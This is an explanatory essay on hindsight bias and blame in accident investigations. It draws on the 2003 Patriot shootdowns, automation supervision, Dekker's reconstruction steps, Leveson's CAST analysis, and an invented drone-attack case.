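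*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, gives the findings of its board of inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, on their screen. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

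The computer had applied very broad criteria, designed to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched them. The crew had little other information. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had covered how to recognise threats but little about false alarms.

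The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the two airmen, but the crew did not know the symbol was likely to change. As far as they could tell, waiting would give a missile time to reach them. The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

The crew had the power to veto the attack, but a veto protects people only if whoever holds it can tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one. This crew's main evidence about the aircraft came from the same computer that had misclassified it. The missing IFF reply was separate evidence, but it also supported the misclassification.

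The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties. With so many more aircraft than missiles, even an accurate system can be dangerous. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly half the "missiles" on its operators' screens would be friendly aircraft.

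| Operators with a veto | False alarms they catch | Friendly aircraft they fire at |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent information and time to check it | 90% | About 1 |
| See little more than the computer's label | 10% | About 7 |

The veto is the same in both rows. The percentages are invented, but the Patriot crews of 2003 were closer to the second row.

In the second shootdown, the operators may never have made a final decision to fire. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot operators saw what seemed to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer could have prevented this by checking the mode first, and it is fair to ask whether he should have known to do so. But a supervisor who expects to decide later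 whether to fire will not treat an order to get ready as the final decision.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for the US Army since its early years, studied its crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that automation had changed their work from operating the weapon to supervising it, which people do badly when they must watch for long periods and then intervene within seconds. Army training had not caught up with the change and relied on routine drills, which do not teach operators when to doubt the computer. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

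Switching the automation off would have made it harder to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that a crew may not have time to assess each one. The Defense Science Board considered the Patriot a success against these missiles, but recommended giving operators more control and better information about the aircraft around them. It also noted that the Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. The army therefore had good reason to fix the problem before the war, when it had far more time than a crew has during an engagement.

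### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that people may blame an accident on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

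Elish's claim resembles Woods and Cook's observation that the search for causes stops at the nearest person who could have acted differently. She adds that automation makes this worse because designers give the machine most of the work and control but leave a human formally responsible for it. The Patriot crew's veto is a good example, since it made them responsible for a decision they could hardly check.

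This pattern is a risk, but it does not always occur. The British board did not blame the Patriot crew, and the Ethiopian investigators put all the blame on the manufacturer. Elish's evidence comes from selected cases, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, so it cannot show how often the pattern occurs.

Supervisors with limited control are also still responsible for using the control they have. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A passenger could have criticised her inattention before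 the crash, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

The NTSB also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. The company could have predicted that people who watch a car drive itself for hours will lose concentration. Yet the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. She neglected her duty, but she may also have been blamed for some of the company's failures.

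The captain of the first Lion Air flight also had time to report the aircraft's problems after landing in Jakarta. He recorded three warnings in the aircraft's log, about airspeed, altitude and a pressure difference. According to KNKT, he did not mention the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches, which someone had returned to their normal position. The rules required him to report every known or suspected defect, regardless of what happened on the next flight.

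He had some excuse. He did not know that MCAS existed, and he thought the faults he had listed had caused the shaking. He also sent the airline a separate safety report saying that the automatic trim was "running to the wrong direction", but the safety department acknowledged it only after the next flight had crashed.

The next crew could have learned from a complete log which switches had stopped the dive, even if the log had not led engineers to the faulty sensor. The procedures for the reported faults would not have found that sensor, and a software error had disabled the warning that would have pointed to it.

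## How can an investigation reconstruct what a decision looked like beforehand?

To judge a pilot or a missile crew fairly, an investigator needs to know what they could see, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention. The investigator has to work this out from recordings, documents and interviews while already knowing the outcome.

Most methods for reconstructing how a decision looked beforehand start from local rationality, the idea that people's actions usually make sense to them at the time. Woods and Cook take this idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who stressed that nobody can consider every fact and alternative that bears on a hard problem. An action can be rational in this sense and still be mistaken or against the rules, because local rationality depends only on the person's own knowledge and goals.

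An airliner crash at Dryden, Ontario, shows how goals can conflict. The captain could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel to reach his destination, but not both. He decided to leave passengers behind, but the airline overruled him and had him take less fuel and refuel at Dryden. Freezing rain began there. He could not shut down the engines, because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to restart them. Safety rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. After further delays he tried to take off with ice on the wings, and crashed.

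At first people blamed the pilot for ignoring an obvious danger. The official inquiry found that the airline's choices and weak regulation had put pressure on him to take off. If he refused, he would strand a full aircraft, cost the airline money and risk a penalty. These pressures help explain why he took off, but they do not show that he was right to, since he could still have refused.

Such pressures are often unwritten. Training slides from the Aerospace Corporation (2023) quote the aviation writer Wilkinson as saying that airlines lecture pilots never to take a chance and then whisper, "Don't cost us time."

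### Dekker's five steps

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker turned local rationality into a procedure for investigators. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes five steps:

1. List what people and machines did, in order, in the words that people in that job would use. "She silenced the alarm" is better than "she lost situational awareness", which is already a theory.
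2. Divide the list into episodes, for example where people changed what they were doing.
3. Establish what information the equipment presented during each episode.
4. Work out which of it people noticed, given their goals, their knowledge and their other tasks.
5. Only then explain their behaviour in psychological terms, and link each explanation to the evidence for it.

The fourth step depends on the difference between data that were *available*, or physically present somewhere, and data that were *observable* to a person busy with other things. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left, towards the mountains. But one display would have helped only if the pilots had selected it, and another only if they had tuned in a particular radio beacon. Even for the instruments that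 were certainly on, the list does not explain why the pilots missed the turn.

The official investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste, citing remarks such as the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent". Dekker objects that they collected these remarks from more than half an hour of flight, and that each was made for its own reasons. An investigator who lists everything before choosing a theme will also see the moments when the crew did not hurry.

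The times on the list should come from recordings where possible. The review *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome as a short sequence of events unfolded, and later tried to recall their estimates. They remembered fairly well how their confidence had grown, but thought it had grown earlier than it did. A witness may similarly be sincere but wrong about when he recognised a danger.

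### An invented case

At 2:15 one morning, a small drone hits a fuel store at an army base and injures two soldiers. The corporal at the radar silenced two alarms about it, at 2:11 and 2:13. The recordings show the drone approaching at 120 km/h, faster than birds normally fly, so the inquiry's first draft concludes that she had all the data she needed.

The radar had given about 40 alarms a night for a month, and all 1,200 had been birds. The table separates her two decisions.

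| | 2:11, first alarm | 2:13, second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Main screen | "Probable bird", 8 km away | "Probable bird", 4 km away |
| Another page, which takes ten seconds to check | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |
| What she was doing | Guiding in a helicopter with a wounded man aboard | Writing up the landing |
| Competing goal | Keeping the landing area open | Finishing her paperwork |
| Other options | Check the speed or raise the alert | Check the speed or raise the alert |
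| What operators had done that month | Almost never checked the speed | Checked it 57 times out of 60 |

The radio recording shows that she was talking to the helicopter's pilot at 2:11, and the computer log shows that she never opened the page with the speed. She could have found the speed there, but the main screen didn't show it and she had little reason to look for it, so silencing the first alarm was reasonable.

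Silencing the second alarm also made sense to her, because she thought the object was the same bird. But the manual required operators to check the speed of any object that set off a second alarm. Dekker warns that a written rule is weak evidence by itself, since ordinary work almost always departs from the rules somewhere. According to the log, though, operators nearly always followed this one. The helicopter had landed, the check took ten seconds, and the soldiers would have had more than a minute to take cover. An inspector could have criticised her for skipping the check even if the object had been a bird.

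### The people above the operator

MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), in which the analyst asks similar questions about everyone who had some control over the danger. As she explains in *Engineering a Safer World*, the analyst records each person's responsibilities, circumstances, unsafe decisions and mistaken beliefs about the system.

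Leveson uses a real chemical spill to show why people's beliefs at the time matter. An operator had sent a remote command to close a valve, and his panel showed the valve as closed. But the panel showed only that he had sent the command, and the tank was still filling. The flow meter read zero, and he did not know that an alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was broken. When an alarm set at a higher level sounded, he turned it off because it gave a false warning about once a month, and he dealt with an important alarm elsewhere. A few minutes later the tank overflowed, and the chemical injured several workers.

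The investigators wrote that the evidence "should have been sufficient" for him to see that the tank was filling, and that he could have called up a record of recent readings. Leveson replies that most of the evidence he had indicated that the tank was not filling, so he had no reason to check the record.

She also writes that phrases such as "should have" in accident reports are almost always a product of hindsight bias, but this is too sweeping. The corporal should have checked the speed at 2:13, and every reason for saying so dates from before the explosion. Still, the phrase is a useful warning sign, and an investigator who uses it needs to be able to state what reason the person had at the time to act differently.

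Investigators using CAST also examine how people passed on information. In 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany. The controller in Zurich who was responsible for both was working alone at two consoles. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the collision coming and tried to call him, but maintenance work had cut off the direct telephone line and the backup had failed.

An analysis of the drone attack might begin like this:

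| | Corporal | Base commander |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Warn the base of drones | Make sure operators can and will give warnings |
| Circumstances | 40 false alarms a night | Closures of the landing area had delayed wounded soldiers |
| Unsafe decision | Silenced the second alarm without checking | Rebuked an operator for raising the alert over some geese |
| Mistaken belief | The object was a bird | Operators would still report anything serious |

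The rebuke may have made the corporal reluctant to raise the alert, though it does not explain why she failed to check the speed. An inquiry that examined only her actions would miss the rebuke, and the next operator would be just as reluctant.

Analysts can also use CAST to study problems other than accidents. A thesis listed by MIT PSAS applies it to the overhaul of the aircraft carrier George Washington to find weaknesses in how the US Navy protects sailors in shipyards from suicide and drug abuse.

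### Which remedies work?

Dekker supports his procedure with arguments and examples but no experiment, so we don't know from his paper how much it reduces hindsight bias. Detail alone may not reduce the bias. Gordon's survey of remedies, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (2014), cites a study in which a longer description of an event produced more bias than a short one, perhaps because it gave readers more material for a coherent story.

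Telling people to ignore the outcome does little, as Fischhoff found with his students in 1975. According to Gordon, detailed warnings about the bias also fail, as do paying people to be accurate, urging them to try harder and telling them they will have to answer for their judgments.

Experienced investigators know about hindsight bias. Hidden, who led the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail accident, wrote that critics must constantly keep in mind "the misleading light of hindsight" (quoted in *Improving learning through interactive case studies*). But Booth (2012) argues in *Warp factor* that people who sincerely believe they have allowed for hindsight are mistaken. He thinks hindsight significantly affected the inquiry into the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

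Writing down other possible outcomes can reduce hindsight bias. In one experiment, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Gordon reports that people have to list the alternatives, because asking them only to consider them had no effect.

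The list of alternatives should be short, because struggling to think of them can increase the bias. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found that how easily thoughts came to mind also mattered when students listed thoughts about a real exam. The review *Hindsight bias* recommends no more than two or three alternatives. For the alarm at 2:11, a reviewer might write that the object could have been a bird, in which case an alert would have kept a wounded man from landing.

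The method does not always work. It had no effect on professional judges who were evaluating auditors, though that is a single experiment. A similar remedy is to have people read both possible endings before they learn the real one. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, this only partly removed the flood's effect on punishment.

**Withholding the outcome** should eliminate hindsight bias, because reviewers cannot be influenced by something they don't know. Experimenters measure the bias by comparison with people who don't know the outcome, so the average of *d* = 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found is a rough guide to how much bias an inquiry could avoid. In practice, reviewers may guess that something went wrong because they were asked to review the case, and whoever prepared the file may have selected the facts that now seem important. One solution, as with intelligence warnings, is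 to give reviewers complete records and mix in records from uneventful periods. Withholding the outcome also deprives reviewers of anything they could legitimately have learned from it, which matters most when the records are poor.

**Asking a fresh panel for forecasts** directly tests whether people could have foreseen an event. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets read lightly disguised versions of the reports from before the Yom Kippur War and estimate the chance of an attack. Every year, they fail to predict the war. This is weak evidence, because she heard it from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures. It would also help to know what chance the cadets gave, because a forecast of 20% may well justify an alert even though it doesn't predict war.

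The inquiry into the drone attack could show both alarms to 20 operators from other bases. Suppose three of them silence the second alarm without checking the speed. This would support the criticism of the corporal, but the panel is so small that the true share of operators who would do the same could easily be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Operators in a test also expect something to happen, so they are probably more alert than they would be at two in the morning. For these reasons, the log of 60 real alarms is better evidence.

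### The trouble with animations

A computer animation meant to put reviewers in the position of the people involved in an accident can increase hindsight bias. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) describes an experiment in which some people read about a traffic accident, with diagrams, and others watched an animation of it. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large among those who watched the animation.

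Stopping the animation before the crash did not solve the problem. People who watched a driver make a mistake, but did not see the accident, were more likely to say they could see a serious accident coming than people who had watched it happen. The researchers named this the propensity effect. It occurred only when people made their judgments close to the moment of the crash, and only with animations, not with still pictures that people paged through at their own pace. The Psychologist quotes the researchers' warning that animation can create "a biased feeling of knowing".

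They tested only traffic accidents, in which the vehicles' movement suggests what will happen next. An animation of an aircraft flying towards a warship has the same feature, so an inquiry should expect the same problem. Such an animation also usually shows the scene from above, a view nobody on board had. In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs recommend comparing several viewpoints, and removing part of the data to see how much the picture changes. To judge the corporal, reviewers should look at what her main screen showed while listening to the helicopter pilot.

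### Does the method excuse everyone?

If every action made sense to the person who took it, the method seems to leave nobody to blame. Neward records this complaint in his notes on one of Dekker's books: the approach "seems overly charitable", and there has to be some accountability.

The best reply is that explaining an action does not justify it, as was also true of the AWACS crew over Iraq. The corporal's second decision made sense to her, but it was still careless by the standard her colleagues met. Local rationality concerns a person's own view, so an inquiry into fault also has to ask whether that view was reasonable and whether the person was to blame for not knowing more. Dekker's *Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* tells investigators "do not try to find where people went wrong". This is good advice for the start of an investigation, but an inquiry into fault eventually has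 to decide whether someone went wrong.

Dekker also states the principle too strongly. He writes that what people do *has* to make sense to them, since otherwise they would not do it. Stated this way, the principle is one that no evidence could count against. It also fits some errors badly, since a pilot who means to lower the flaps but pulls the wrong lever has not done what made sense to him.

An investigator who assumes that a decision had a good reason will usually find one, so he needs to test the reason he finds. If the corporal also skipped the check on nights when she had no paperwork, the paperwork does not explain why she skipped it this time. Dekker asks investigators to show how they got from the evidence to their conclusions so that others can check, and he accepts that any reconstruction remains open to revision. This is especially important after a battle, since Roberts found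 that guesses about the Vincennes crew had become accepted facts.

Another objection is that the method moves the blame up to managers and designers. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some enlightened people explain that the real failures were those of managers and designers, who protest that they did not know what the consequences would be. A small voice in the crowd adds, "And remember you have the benefit of hindsight," and the enlightened people don't know what to say.

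They could have answered by treating the managers the same way as the operator. Leveson accepts that hindsight bias can affect judgments of people at any level. The base commander knew that there had been 1,200 false alarms and no real ones, and that closing the landing area had delayed wounded soldiers. On that evidence, discouraging needless alerts was sensible. If an officer had warned him in writing that operators were now afraid to raise the alert, he had a reason to change his approach, and the inquiry could fairly criticise him for ignoring the warning. Without such evidence, blaming him would repeat the mistake in the inquiry's first draft.

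### Explaining, preventing and holding to account

Much of the dispute arises because people want different things from an inquiry, and evidence that is enough for one purpose may not be enough for another.

| Purpose | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why did she silence the alarms? | What she saw, what she was doing and what she usually did |
| Preventing | What would stop the next attack? | That a change would work in many cases, at an acceptable cost |
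| Holding to account | Was she at fault? | That she had the time, authority and sufficient reason to act differently, and that a competent colleague would have |

Learning from a failure can also conflict with establishing fault. Woods and Cook note that successful organisations encourage people to report problems before an accident happens. If the commander uses the corporal's interview to punish her, the next operator has a reason to say less. It may therefore be better to establish fault in a separate inquiry that relies on the recordings and logs.

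Hindsight is useful for preventing future failures. Roese and Vohs think it is appropriate to use the lessons of an outcome to plan for the future, but a mistake to judge past decision-makers by them. Dekker likewise thinks counterfactuals can help investigators find countermeasures but do not explain what people did.

Suppose the base now tells operators to check the speed after every alarm. The corporal had no good reason to do this at 2:11, but the base has since learned that its radar can label a drone as a bird, and 40 ten-second checks take less than seven minutes a night. Either checking the speed or raising the alert at every alarm would have given the soldiers time to take cover, but only the speed check is a good rule, because raising the alert each time would close the landing area 40 times a night.

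The base should still test the new rule on its recordings of the 1,200 birds and on slower drones, to make sure it does not fit only this attack. It could also ask the manufacturer to show the speed on the main screen, so busy operators do not have to look for it. Once the rule is in force, an operator who has time for the check but skips it after a first alarm will be at fault, although the corporal was not.
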